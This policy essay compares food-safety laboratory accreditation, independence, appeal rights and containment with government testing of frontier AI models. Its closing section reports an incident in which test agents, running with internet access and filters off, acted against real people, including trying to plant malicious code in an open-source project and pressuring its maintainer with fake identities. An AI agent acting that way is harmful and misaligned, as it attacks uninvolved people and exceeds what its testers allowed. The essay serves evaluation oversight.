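- Article 42 lets authorities designate a laboratory temporarily for a method outside its scope, for instance when EU law newly requires the method or an emergency calls for it. The designation lasts up to a year, and the authorities can renew it once.
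- If no official laboratory is able to run a new or particularly uncommon test, authorities can turn to one that doesn't meet the usual conditions.

The last exception most closely matches the position of AI testing today. Even under this strict law, a ministry need not wait for accreditation before ordering a test that hardly anyone has run. The *Trichinella* exception would be harder to copy, because AI institutes have no prescribed methods or regular proficiency tests to take the place of accreditation.

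### What the AI schemes vouch for

Several schemes already offer some form of official or professional approval for work on AI, and they vouch for quite different things.

| Scheme | Who can get it | What it vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Organisations that provide or use AI | The way the organisation manages its AI work |
| AI Tester Accreditation Programme, Singapore | Testing firms | Competence in specific tests of AI applications |
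| CREST's Security Testing of AI | Cybersecurity firms | Competence in testing the security of systems that use AI |
| California's SB 813 | Evaluation organisations | Expertise, independence and documented methods |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate provides the least information about test results. The standard covers an organisation's leadership, planning, operations and continual improvement, according to *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026). A company could review risks in an orderly way and still release a model whose safeguards fail.

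An accreditor assesses the certifier, the certifier audits the company, and the company tests its own models. By autumn 2025, the UK's accreditor, UKAS, had seven certifiers close to accreditation for this work and another 12 applying. One of the seven, the British Standards Institution, was the first to receive it, on 17 November 2025 (BSI (2025)). India's accreditor has published its own criteria for such certifiers (NABCB (2026)).

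Singapore's programme is closer to laboratory accreditation. The government announced it in May 2026, when businesses struggled to find capable testers because nobody had clearly defined what made a tester qualified (EDB, 2026). The programme is now open, and its first five firms received accreditation on 14 October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026).

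To be accredited by the AI Verify Foundation, a firm must show that it can perform the specific testing services it claims to offer. According to its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the foundation checks these services against guidelines such as Singapore's Starter Kit for testing applications built on language models. It also considers the firm's track record, finances, operations and commitment to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months.

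The published criteria don't mention ISO/IEC 17025. The foundation is a subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026), and IMDA also wrote the Starter Kit. So one public body is responsible for both the guideline and the accreditation. IMDA and EnterpriseSG explain that the planned international standard ISO/IEC 42119-8 builds partly on the same kit. This could eventually give the scheme a broader basis.

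The foundation acknowledges that accreditation doesn't guarantee that an AI system is safe, and that a test covers an agreed set of risks at one moment and doesn't cover later updates. The scheme is meant for applications, such as a bank's chatbot. A firm that tests these well may have no experience measuring whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon.

CREST, an international nonprofit that accredits cybersecurity firms, launched its own standard for AI testing in August 2026. The standard covers a firm's technical expertise, the competence of its testers, its methods and tools, its quality controls, and the evidence behind its conclusions, according to *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026). Firms must also hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a client's systems) or apply for both accreditations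 together.

These firms test the whole system, including the data, tools and other software connected to the model. This suits a customer who wants to know whether an attacker could steal files through its new assistant, but it is less helpful for comparing models. *Ten firms earn first CREST accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing* (Compare the Cloud) concerns a separate standard from July, which covers how firms use AI in their own work, so being on that list does not show that a firm can test AI.

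*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a California law, passed in September 2026, that lets a state agency designate organisations to evaluate AI. Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods, but the law doesn't require developers to use the designated organisations. Illinois, by contrast, will require large frontier developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2028.

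A European food authority can rely on an accreditor for much of the work of judging whether a laboratory is competent. California's agency will have to judge competence another way. Kalkar and colleagues note that many of the American bills acknowledge a lack of standards, or of authorities able to assess the evaluators.

ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation now covers some simpler AI tests. A laboratory at Dong-Eui University in Busan added a standard for measuring machine-learning performance to its accredited scope, according to Asia Business Daily's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Expands AI Sector*. The standard covers classification tasks, such as sorting pictures into categories, so the laboratory can compare a program's output with known labels. A2LA, a large American accreditor, lists no programme specifically for AI, although its list includes specialities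 as narrow as testing putting greens.

### The British decision to start with people

The UK government considered accrediting firms that test or audit AI and decided that the market was not ready. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes that firms use, and accrediting the firms. The government prioritised the first option, but thought that creating a regulated profession immediately might be premature and asked for a code of ethics and a skills framework first.

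The UK's AI assurance market had more than 524 companies and was worth about £1 billion in 2024, but buyers couldn't easily tell good services from bad ones. Some certificates for AI assurance skills existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. The government also found few standards that an accreditor could use, and firms' services varied so much that general requirements would be difficult to write.

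A consortium led by BCS, the British professional body for computing, has since taken up the work for an initial year. Its members include UKAS and the National Physical Laboratory, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. Certifying people first makes some sense in a field where methods change quickly, since a good statistician remains useful when a benchmark goes out of date. But a person's certificate can't show that the laboratory gave them enough time, computing power or access to the model.

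### Is accreditation premature?

The main argument against accrediting AI testing laboratories now is that an accreditor vouches for a laboratory's competence in a method, and a competent laboratory will reliably get bad results if the method is bad. A laboratory could be accredited for correctly running a test that misses half of all dangerous models. The methods of testing for dangerous capabilities are not yet settled, so accreditation could give weak tests undeserved authority. It could also keep those tests in use, because a laboratory that has gone through an assessment has a reason not to change anything.

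The British roadmap similarly says that process certification may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and makes it harder for firms to update their services. Standards bodies are unlikely to keep up either. The team that led the work on ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of how to test AI systems, spent more than five years on it, according to ETRI, the Korean institute that announced it.

Flexible scopes address fairly well the worry that accreditation would freeze test methods. When the old token limits for hacking tests became too low for newer models in late 2025, a laboratory with a flexible scope could have raised its limit within weeks. It could not have used the same scope to start running human uplift studies, which need different skills and validation.

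Flexible scopes require the accreditor to trust the laboratory to change its own methods. An accreditor can take that risk with a food laboratory that has validated dozens of methods over 20 years. No AI testing laboratory has such a history, so it would make sense to permit only small changes at first, such as a new token limit or a new set of similar questions, and allow larger ones after a few good assessments.

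Short validity periods are a second safeguard. The Malaysian schedule is valid for five years, and the register of KOLAS, Korea's national accreditor, lists a four-year period for one testing laboratory. If an accreditor had approved the 2.5-million-token method for four years in January 2025, the approval would run until January 2029. Under Singapore's 12-month period, it would have ended in January 2026, shortly after the limit became a problem. The difference is smaller in practice because accreditors visit during the longer periods and can suspend or reduce a scope, but yearly renewal still requires someone to reconsider whether the test is worth running.

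Limiting accreditation to a narrow scope does the most to address the concern about authority. According to ILAC, Italy's accreditor, Accredia, encouraged medical laboratories to begin with a few validated examinations and add others at later visits, and 50 laboratories gained accreditation over eight years. An AI testing laboratory could likewise begin with fixed questions or a single set of agent tasks under fixed conditions.

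ISO/IEC 17025 also gives assessors some protection against bad methods, because it requires a laboratory to validate a method for its intended use. If a laboratory claims that its test shows whether an AI model is safe to release, assessors should ask for evidence and refuse to accredit the test for that use if there is none. Laboratories can already provide evidence for narrower claims, such as that a test measures the share of 100 tasks a model solves under stated conditions. The objection is therefore weak against accrediting such measurements, and assessing them would address many ordinary faults in AI testing.

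Governments care most about conclusions such as whether a hacking score corresponds to a given danger. The evidence for that link is missing, and no choice of accreditation scope can supply it. A minister may also see an accreditation mark on a report without reading the scope. Laboratories could reduce the risk of misunderstanding by printing the relevant scope entry next to each result and putting any judgement about danger in a separate part of the report, without the mark.

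Open-ended red-teaming needs a different approach because it has no fixed procedure to validate. Accreditors use a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17020, for inspection, which can rest on professional judgement. A2LA already has a programme under this standard for cybersecurity inspection bodies. In June 2026 ANAB, another American accreditor, announced that it had accredited NVIDIA's inspection laboratory for robots and other physical AI systems (ANAB (2026)). The laboratory serves companies that build with NVIDIA's own safety platform, so it is a more useful precedent for the type of accreditation than for independence. For a red team, assessors could examine the members' experience, the hours they spent and the records behind each finding.

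### Who could assess a state AI testing body?

Accreditors routinely assess government laboratories. KOLAS, for example, reaccredited a provincial animal hygiene laboratory in Korea after evaluating its quality system, staff, equipment and facilities (Asia Business Daily's *Gyeonggi Provincial Animal Hygiene Laboratory Reaccredited as a KOLAS-Accredited Testing Institution*). The difficulty in accrediting a body such as the UK AI Security Institute would be finding assessors who understand its tests well enough to spot flaws.

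To get the expertise it needed for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, UKAS set up a technical advisory committee and hired specialists under contract. Accredia asked scientific societies to help identify experts, then trained them as assessors. But auditing a management system takes different knowledge from judging whether a scaffold limited a model's performance, and many of the people who can judge that work for developers or for the institutes themselves.

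The workload is manageable if the scheme covers only state bodies. If each of the 11 jurisdictions with such a body needed three specialists for one week a year, the total would be 33 specialist-weeks, less than one person's working year. Extending the scheme to hundreds of commercial firms might not be manageable.

A sensible team to assess the British institute might have a lead assessor from UKAS, who knows ISO/IEC 17025, and technical assessors from the institutes in Canada and Japan. Each institute would learn from visiting the others, much as accreditors do in their own peer evaluations. However, members of the Network have written their guidance together and may overlook the same problems, so the team should include someone from outside the Network, perhaps a statistician from a metrology institute or a penetration tester.

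The assessors could also bring a frozen model with a planted fault that the institute's staff don't know about, and watch how the staff look for it. Peer assessors might approve a plausible procedure because they use it in their own laboratories, but they would find that harder if they had just seen it miss the fault.

Secrecy will sometimes limit the choice of assessors. For tests on biological weapons or classified hacking tools, a government may refuse foreign assessors and insist on its own cleared staff. The American centre has another problem because its parent, NIST, runs its own laboratory accreditation programme. A2LA or ANAB could assess the centre instead, but they would need assessors with the technical knowledge and permission to see the results.

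## Independence from developers and from government

Accreditors ask whether anyone could put pressure on a laboratory's staff, but they have no say over who owns the laboratory, who funds it, or who can stop it from publishing.

Suppose a laboratory finds 2.8 micrograms of aflatoxin B1 per kilogram in a shipment of peanuts, above the legal limit of 2.0. The importer stands to lose the shipment. The ministry may be negotiating a trade deal with the exporting country. The body that set the limit may not want evidence that many shipments fail it, and the laboratory's funder can cut its budget next year. A laboratory protected from one of these pressures can still be exposed to another. A state grant, for example, makes it less dependent on importers but more dependent on the minister.

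### How food law protects a laboratory

Articles 93 and 100 of the EU's Official Controls Regulation require EU and national reference laboratories to be impartial, free from conflicts of interest, and clear of any situation that could affect their professional conduct, even indirectly. A laboratory that earned half its income from one feed company would probably break this rule, even if nobody could show that it had changed a result.

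Neither article requires a laboratory to be outside government. The Friedrich-Loeffler-Institut, which confirms avian influenza in Germany, is a federal institute under the agriculture ministry. A division of labour helps protect its independence, because the scientists can't change the legal definition of a highly pathogenic virus to suit a result, and the officials who order the cull don't produce the result.

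Public money pays for most of this work. Importers also pay fees for many border checks, including laboratory tests. But they pay the authority, which chooses the laboratory, and the fee doesn't depend on the result.

The Commission can withdraw an EU reference laboratory's designation only if the laboratory no longer meets the requirements, so it cannot do so merely because a result is unwelcome. Fixed terms can protect against complacency, but they can also weaken independence, because a laboratory near the end of its term may want to please the Commission. National authorities audit their reference laboratories unless the accreditor's visits make this unnecessary.

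Perhaps the best protection is that other countries have laboratories too. If a ministry persuaded its own laboratory to overlook an outbreak, laboratories in importing countries might still find the virus.

### The right to a second expert opinion

Article 35 of the same regulation gives a food business the right to a second expert opinion at its own expense. The basic right is to a document review, in which another qualified expert checks how the inspector took the sample and how the laboratory tested it.

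If the business asks at the time of sampling, the inspector must also take enough material for a second test, where this is relevant, appropriate and technically feasible. Sometimes it isn't, because the food spoils quickly or there is too little of it. Contamination can also be uneven. A few mouldy nuts can contain most of the toxin in a sack, so a second handful might be clean even though the first result was right. Laboratories therefore grind and mix the sample before dividing it.

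If the second opinion leads to a dispute, a member state may allow the business to ask another official laboratory to review the first test and, where appropriate, run a new one. The authorities must still act promptly against the danger, so the business cannot resume selling the peanuts just because it has appealed.

Britain has an older system for settling disputes over test results. An officer divides a sample into three parts. The authority's analyst tests one, the owner can have another tested, and the officer keeps the third under seal. If the first two results conflict, the Government Chemist, a public referee, tests the sealed part.

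### One ministry for farmers and consumers

In November 1986, pathologists at the Central Veterinary Laboratory in Weybridge identified a new brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). The laboratory belonged to the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, which promoted British farming and was responsible for much of food safety.

The scientists had found BSE quickly, but the State Veterinary Service kept information about it from the public in the first half of 1987. According to Lord Phillips's public inquiry, which reported in 2000, this embargo made it harder to find out how far the disease had spread. Vets who had never heard of BSE were unlikely to report it.

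In 1989 a government working party judged the risk to humans from BSE to be remote, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance far more than the warning. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of cameras. Six years later, the government announced that BSE was the most likely explanation for ten cases of a new fatal brain disease, which has killed 178 people in the UK.

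The inquiry concluded that the government had not lied and that the ministry's policy had not been to favour farmers over consumers. Officials believed the risk was remote and worried too much about causing alarm. A conflict of interest can do harm even if nobody falsifies a test, because it affects which findings people publish, how soon, and with which caveats.

The UK government opened the Food Standards Agency in 2000. The agency has its own board, answers to Parliament through health ministers, and can publish the advice it gives to ministers. The government dissolved the agriculture ministry a year later. In the EU, the European Food Safety Authority, founded in 2002, assesses risks, while the Commission and the member states decide what to do about them.

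The reform created another public body that could speak about food safety without the farming minister's permission. It did not depend on moving the Weybridge laboratory out of government. The laboratory stayed under the agriculture ministry's successor and is now part of the agency that supplies the brucellosis serum.

The UK AI Security Institute's position is a little like Weybridge's. Its parent department wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and in 2025 the government signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered the use of AI in public services. The institute tests the same companies' models. Unlike the old ministry, it isn't a regulator, and it publishes much of its work. But it lacks the Food Standards Agency's legal power to publish advice.

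### What developers control

The British and American institutes test closed models under voluntary agreements. A developer can refuse testing, and this may influence even the tests that go ahead, because an institute that offends a company might not get access to the company's next model.

Developers can also choose when and how thoroughly outsiders test. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes developers bringing in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. Some of this discretion is reasonable, because testing a half-trained model may reveal little about the finished one. But a company that controls the timing can also invite testers too late for their findings to affect the release.

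The choice of assessor matters even more. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and three evaluators each have an independent 50% chance of finding it. A developer that hires all three and publishes only the most favourable report has a seven in eight chance of being able to publish one that misses the ability. The public could be misled even if every evaluator were honest and competent. One remedy is to register each test before it begins, so that outsiders know how many reports to expect.

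Access time is also limited. Under a rejected May draft of Executive Order 14409, the US government would have had up to 90 days with a model before its release to trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows up to 30 days but sets no minimum, so a developer could provide access for only two days and still comply.

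A developer may also have a say over what evaluators publish. METR disclosed in its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text because the company had shared sensitive information. METR added that its other reports were not subject to this requirement. A company can reasonably ask evaluators to remove trade secrets. A fair agreement would give the company a fixed period to request removals but no power to delete findings, and would require the evaluator to mark each removal.

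Funding raises similar problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation, developed the FrontierMath benchmark with funding from OpenAI and gave the company access to most of the problems. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Readers had a right to know who had paid for the test and seen the questions, although the arrangement doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them. Evaluators can also depend on developers for donated computing.

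Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes the current system of outside assessments as unsustainable. One possible solution, modelled on border fees for food, is for developers to pay a fixed amount into a public fund and for a public body to choose the evaluator. Developers would still provide the money, but they could not reward an evaluator for a favourable result or switch to another after a bad one.

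Staff movement is harder to deal with. Geoffrey Irving joined the British institute from Google DeepMind, and Paul Christiano had led a team at OpenAI before becoming head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Both brought knowledge that governments badly needed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, people who can test frontier capabilities in a scientifically valid way will be the scarcest resource, and this expertise has increasingly moved into private companies.

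A ban on hiring from developers would therefore do more harm than good, and narrower rules make more sense. New staff could sell any shares in AI companies and avoid working on their former employer's models for two years. The rules should also cover staff who are leaving, since a tester who hopes to work for a company next year has a reason to judge its models leniently now.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for independent evaluators to work inside frontier laboratories (Federation of American Scientists, *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, 2026). This would solve many access problems. Official vets work inside slaughterhouses and see the people they inspect every day, but they answer to the state and can legally stop production. An evaluator whom the company can remove is in a much weaker position.

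### A classified benchmark and an unpublished framework

Government control also creates conflicts. Under Executive Order 14409, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop the classified hacking benchmark with other officials. According to the text in the Federal Register, they may share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company isn't guaranteed to see its own result.

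The separate framework contains the terms on which developers let the government test their models. The order does not require it to be classified or published. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was complete but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day, White House staff went through it with companies.

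Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the preview. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent. So some of the companies whose models the government will test have read the rules, but many of their smaller competitors have not.

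The missing details also matter for judging the testers' independence. The framework should set out the rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a developer can block a report, or whether government testers can warn the public about a danger.

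In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the undisclosed framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). A coalition from the left and right also called for its publication. The government soon gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The framework was still unpublished a month later.

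### Closer to the White House

The American centre that tests AI models has been moving closer to the White House. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help run it. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this account to The Information, a news site that had spoken to officials.

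On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the discussions and asked for anonymity. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre, according to the story on ABC News.

Critics fear that the White House could politicise the centre's decisions, or that staff could change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result. But the centre has stopped publishing its reports on models, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing if someone had. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

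The BSE embargo is a fair comparison here, though not in every respect. The Weybridge scientists did their work properly, but the government did damage by keeping their findings internal. An informal reporting line adds to the problem because it may leave no record of who asked for a change. With a formal one, an inspector or a congressional committee would at least know where to look.

The arrangement may also have benefits. According to Reuters, an unnamed White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown why the centre's leaders should be closer to decisions on AI. Others told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre, which has a small budget, more prominence and perhaps more money.

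But influence that depends on personal access can disappear quickly. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, coordinated the departments that deal with AI for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. When she left the post, the administration had to find a new way to coordinate them. A laboratory with a legal mandate and its own budget is less vulnerable to a change of staff.

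### The NSA's two roles

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, an October 2026 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

If the NSA wrongly designates a harmless model, the developer loses time and the government wastes resources. If it misses a dangerous one, the model may reach users without the safeguards it needs. Liu adds that secrecy could discourage developers from taking part, because they can't examine the benchmark or check that the NSA treats every company alike.

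Combining the roles also lets the agency adjust the standard after seeing the result. Suppose a model succeeds in 41% of attempts. The NSA would designate it if the threshold were 40%, but not if it were 45%. If the threshold is secret, a developer can't tell whether the agency chose it before or after the test. In food control, by contrast, an importer can look up the aflatoxin limit before the goods are shipped.

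Liu's main proposal is to give the testing to federally funded research and development centres. These are nonprofit or university-run institutions that work for a government sponsor under long-term contracts. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money, and they already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances.

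The process would have five steps:

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmark.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a research centre.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps the full logs and code versions.
4. It reports whether the model exceeds each threshold, does not exceed it, or remains undetermined.
5. The NSA's director makes the final decision.

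The "undetermined" category is a good idea, since forcing a yes or no would hide weak evidence. The logs are probably the most useful part of the proposal because they would let an inspector check later how the testers reached their conclusion.

The Federation of American Scientists roughly estimates that running the system would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. With 15 to 30 evaluations a year, the ongoing cost would be $0.7–3.3 million per evaluation. The work would need 38 to 58 staff-years annually, less than 1% of the 6,053 that Congress allows the Defense Department to buy from such centres.

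The proposal would do more for independence from developers than from government. The Defense Department sponsors all the centres Liu names, including a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses that it sponsors through the NSA. A centre that repeatedly embarrassed its sponsor might worry about its next contract. Liu acknowledges that the centres are not perfectly insulated but considers them a significant improvement, which seems right.

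The Federation of American Scientists' earlier paper, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, proposes a national AI laboratory under the Commerce Department. This would avoid dependence on the NSA, but the laboratory would also support export promotion. A laboratory that both helps to sell American models abroad and tests them for danger would have much the same conflict of interest as the old British agriculture ministry.

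Liu also wants NIST to consult the public and then publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners, the organisations that get early access to powerful models. The order contains no such criteria, although early access could be worth a great deal to a company. Applicants would have to show, for instance, that they can protect the model and that they keep records of how they use it. A commercial relationship with the developer would not count in their favour. This reform would cost about $2.5 million at first and would not require the government to reveal any test questions.

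### What secrecy protects

Serious arguments support the government's approach. Published hacking tasks leak into training data, and a detailed account of what a model can attack could help criminals. The NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian institute, so it may draw out abilities that others miss. Developers may also share more with an agency that can keep secrets. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed the classified benchmarks and closer coordination with industry as important steps toward a more systematic approach.

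Concern about misuse also seems to have led the White House to limit the American centre's role in a June directive. The directive came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

These arguments justify keeping test questions and the details of successful attacks secret. They are much less convincing as reasons to hide the appeals procedure, the criteria for trusted partners, or the number of models tested. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out that drug and vehicle regulators use some combination of published criteria, public consultation, and records that courts or experts can eventually review.

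One compromise is to keep the benchmark classified but publish a simple rule, based on computing power or capability, for which models the government will review. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* compares this to export controls on chips, which use public measures such as processor speed. But after the United States restricted exports of its fastest chips to China in 2022, Nvidia designed slower versions that stayed just within the limits. AI developers might similarly build models just under a computing threshold. That would do less harm if the threshold only triggered a review and officials could still ask to test models below it.

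The NSA could also prove that it had chosen a secret threshold in advance. Before the test, it would write down the threshold and the scoring rules, add a long random string, and publish a checksum of the whole text. The checksum would not reveal the threshold, and the random string would prevent anyone who knew the wording of the rules from finding it by trying every value from 1% to 100%. If a dispute arose, a judge or inspector with clearance could read the original text and confirm that it produced the same checksum.

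### A second opinion on an AI result

Suppose an agency finds that a model succeeded in 205 of 500 hacking attempts, or 41%. The threshold is 40%, and the developer disputes the result.

As with food, the cheapest first step is to review the records. AI testers have unusually good ones, because a reviewer can read every command that a model issued, whereas a chemist can't replay an extraction. The reviewer might find that in 12 of the successes the model had copied the flag from a solution online. Removing those successes leaves 193 out of 500, or 38.6%, which is below the threshold. Or the reviewer might find 30 failed attempts in which the target computer never started. Excluding those gives 205 out of 470, or 43.6%, which is further above the threshold and so a worse result for the developer that asked for the review.

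The reviewer needs the complete logs, the scoring rules and the threshold. If the benchmark is classified, the reviewer also needs a security clearance and must not work for the agency that ran the test or for the developer. The developer might have to accept a decision without being able to read the full reasons for it, which is unsatisfactory but better than having no review.

If the records don't settle a dispute, a second laboratory has to repeat the test on the same model. The British practice of dividing a food sample into three parts would work fairly well here. Before testing begins, the developer would set aside a frozen copy of the model with its system prompt, safeguards and serving software, and the agency would record the checksums. The agency, the developer's chosen expert and, if necessary, a referee would all test that copy.

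The laboratories also need a rule for conflicting results. Dropping a finding whenever a second laboratory doesn't confirm it would favour developers. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If the developer of every flagged model appeals and a clean retest cancels the finding, a dangerous model remains flagged only when both laboratories catch it. If their errors are independent, this happens 81% of the time, so the share of dangerous models missed rises from 10% to 19%. The share of harmless models flagged falls from 5% to 0.25%.

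A referee can decide between two measurements of aflatoxin, or between two AI scores obtained under fixed conditions. But in a best-effort test the two results don't carry equal weight, so one laboratory's break-in should stand if the referee confirms it was genuine, even if every attempt by the other laboratory failed.

Food businesses appeal against bad test results, and AI developers would do the same. Developers have no reason to question a pass, although a missed danger could matter more to the public than a false alarm. A fair system would therefore let a regulator request a second test of a model that had passed, and would retest a few passing models chosen at random.

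If the whole process has to fit into 30 days and the first laboratory takes three weeks, only nine days remain for the review and any retest. The research centres in Liu's proposal might therefore be more useful as a second laboratory than as the first. The NSA would test each model, and the centres would handle only disputes and random checks. They could prepare their equipment in advance, and the cost would be lower. During an appeal, any safeguards that the first result had triggered would stay in place, as they do for food.

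A laboratory in another country would be more independent of the US government than any of these centres. But Axios reports that it is unclear whether foreign governments can qualify as trusted partners under the framework.

Cost could also make the right useless for smaller developers. Based on the estimated running costs of Liu's system, a complete retest might cost more than $1 million, which a university group that releases an open-weight model probably could not afford. The government could make the review of the records free and refund the cost of a retest if the appeal succeeds.

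For now, a developer in the United States has no such right under the executive order, which expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. In the EU, a company that the Commission fines under the AI Act can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. But judges can't run a hacking test, and the Act has no equivalent of Article 35 entitling the company to a second test.

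## Containment of dangerous tests

Settling a disputed result often means handling dangerous material again. Disease reference laboratories do this more than most laboratories because confirming diagnoses, keeping strains and checking reagents can all involve live virus. In a country free of a disease, a laboratory freezer may hold the only live virus for hundreds of miles, so a leak could cause the kind of outbreak the laboratory is meant to detect.

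When AI evaluators test a model for hacking ability, they often switch off the safeguards that protect the public, then give the model tools and a target. This makes the version in the laboratory more dangerous than the one on sale.

### A broken drain in Surrey

On 3 August 2007, vets confirmed foot-and-mouth disease in cattle on a Surrey farm a few miles from the Pirbright site, which housed the Institute for Animal Health and its world reference laboratory for the disease. The institute shared the site with Merial, which made vaccines, and a much smaller company, Stabilitech.

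The institute's scientists identified the virus as O1 BFS, a laboratory strain that came from a British outbreak in 1967 and no longer circulated in animals. This result implicated the reference laboratory's own site, where all three occupants were working with the strain, as Raleigh (2007) reported in *Foot & Mouth outbreak linked to process failings*.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published the final report on its investigation five weeks after the outbreak began (HSE, 2007). Merial treated its waste water once, then sent it through a drain to the institute for final treatment. HSE judged it likely that water containing live virus had leaked from the drain into the soil, according to VetClick's *Leaky Drain Led To Foot And Mouth Outbreak* (2007). The pipes were broken and there had been heavy rain. Vehicles from building work on the site then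 probably carried contaminated mud out to the road. According to The Scientist, HSE found that the site had not adequately controlled the movement of people and vehicles.

According to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published*, HSE thought the virus had probably entered the drain from Merial, but Merial had met its duty to pre-treat the waste. The failure was in the pipe between two organisations. People on the site had known for years that the old pipes needed work, but nobody had paid for it.

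The disease reached eight farms. No alarm at the laboratories had gone off, and it was sick cattle that revealed the leak.

The agriculture ministry, Defra, licensed and inspected work with the virus. It was also one of the institute's customers, and an independent review by Brian Spratt highlighted this potential conflict of interest, according to the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills' *Sixth Report*. The government accepted the recommendations of this review and a later one on regulation, and HSE took over inspection and enforcement. A second accidental leak occurred at Pirbright in November 2007, before the reforms were complete. Iain Anderson, who reviewed the government's response to the outbreak, described "a creeping degradation of standards" at the site (The Irish Times' *UK FMD blamed on 'shabby' facilities*).

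### Rules for laboratories that hold live virus

In Great Britain, a laboratory needs a licence to keep foot-and-mouth virus, and the Health and Safety Executive inspects it. The air pressure inside has to be lower than outside so that air leaks in, not out, and filters clean the exhaust air. Staff treat all waste water with heat or chemicals and check that the treatment has worked before they release it. They shower on the way out and stay away from cattle, sheep and pigs for several days.

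Containment measures depend on the agent. A witness told the Commons committee that a laboratory working with prions, the agents that cause BSE, could get consent to leave out protections against airborne spread because prions don't spread that way. The witness thought this was a strength because applicants have to think about what they will actually do. European standards for foot-and-mouth laboratories are also tiered, with much stricter requirements for laboratories that grow live virus than for those that test only inactivated samples.

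AI tests could also be grouped into tiers by how much containment they need. A set of multiple-choice questions needs hardly any, while an agent with hacking tools and no safeguards needs a great deal.

### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to break into. It ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)), and the other was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

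In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but its staff wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as was common practice, so the agents did not have to break out of anything. Its staff had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, though agents in other runs misbehaved with correct instructions.

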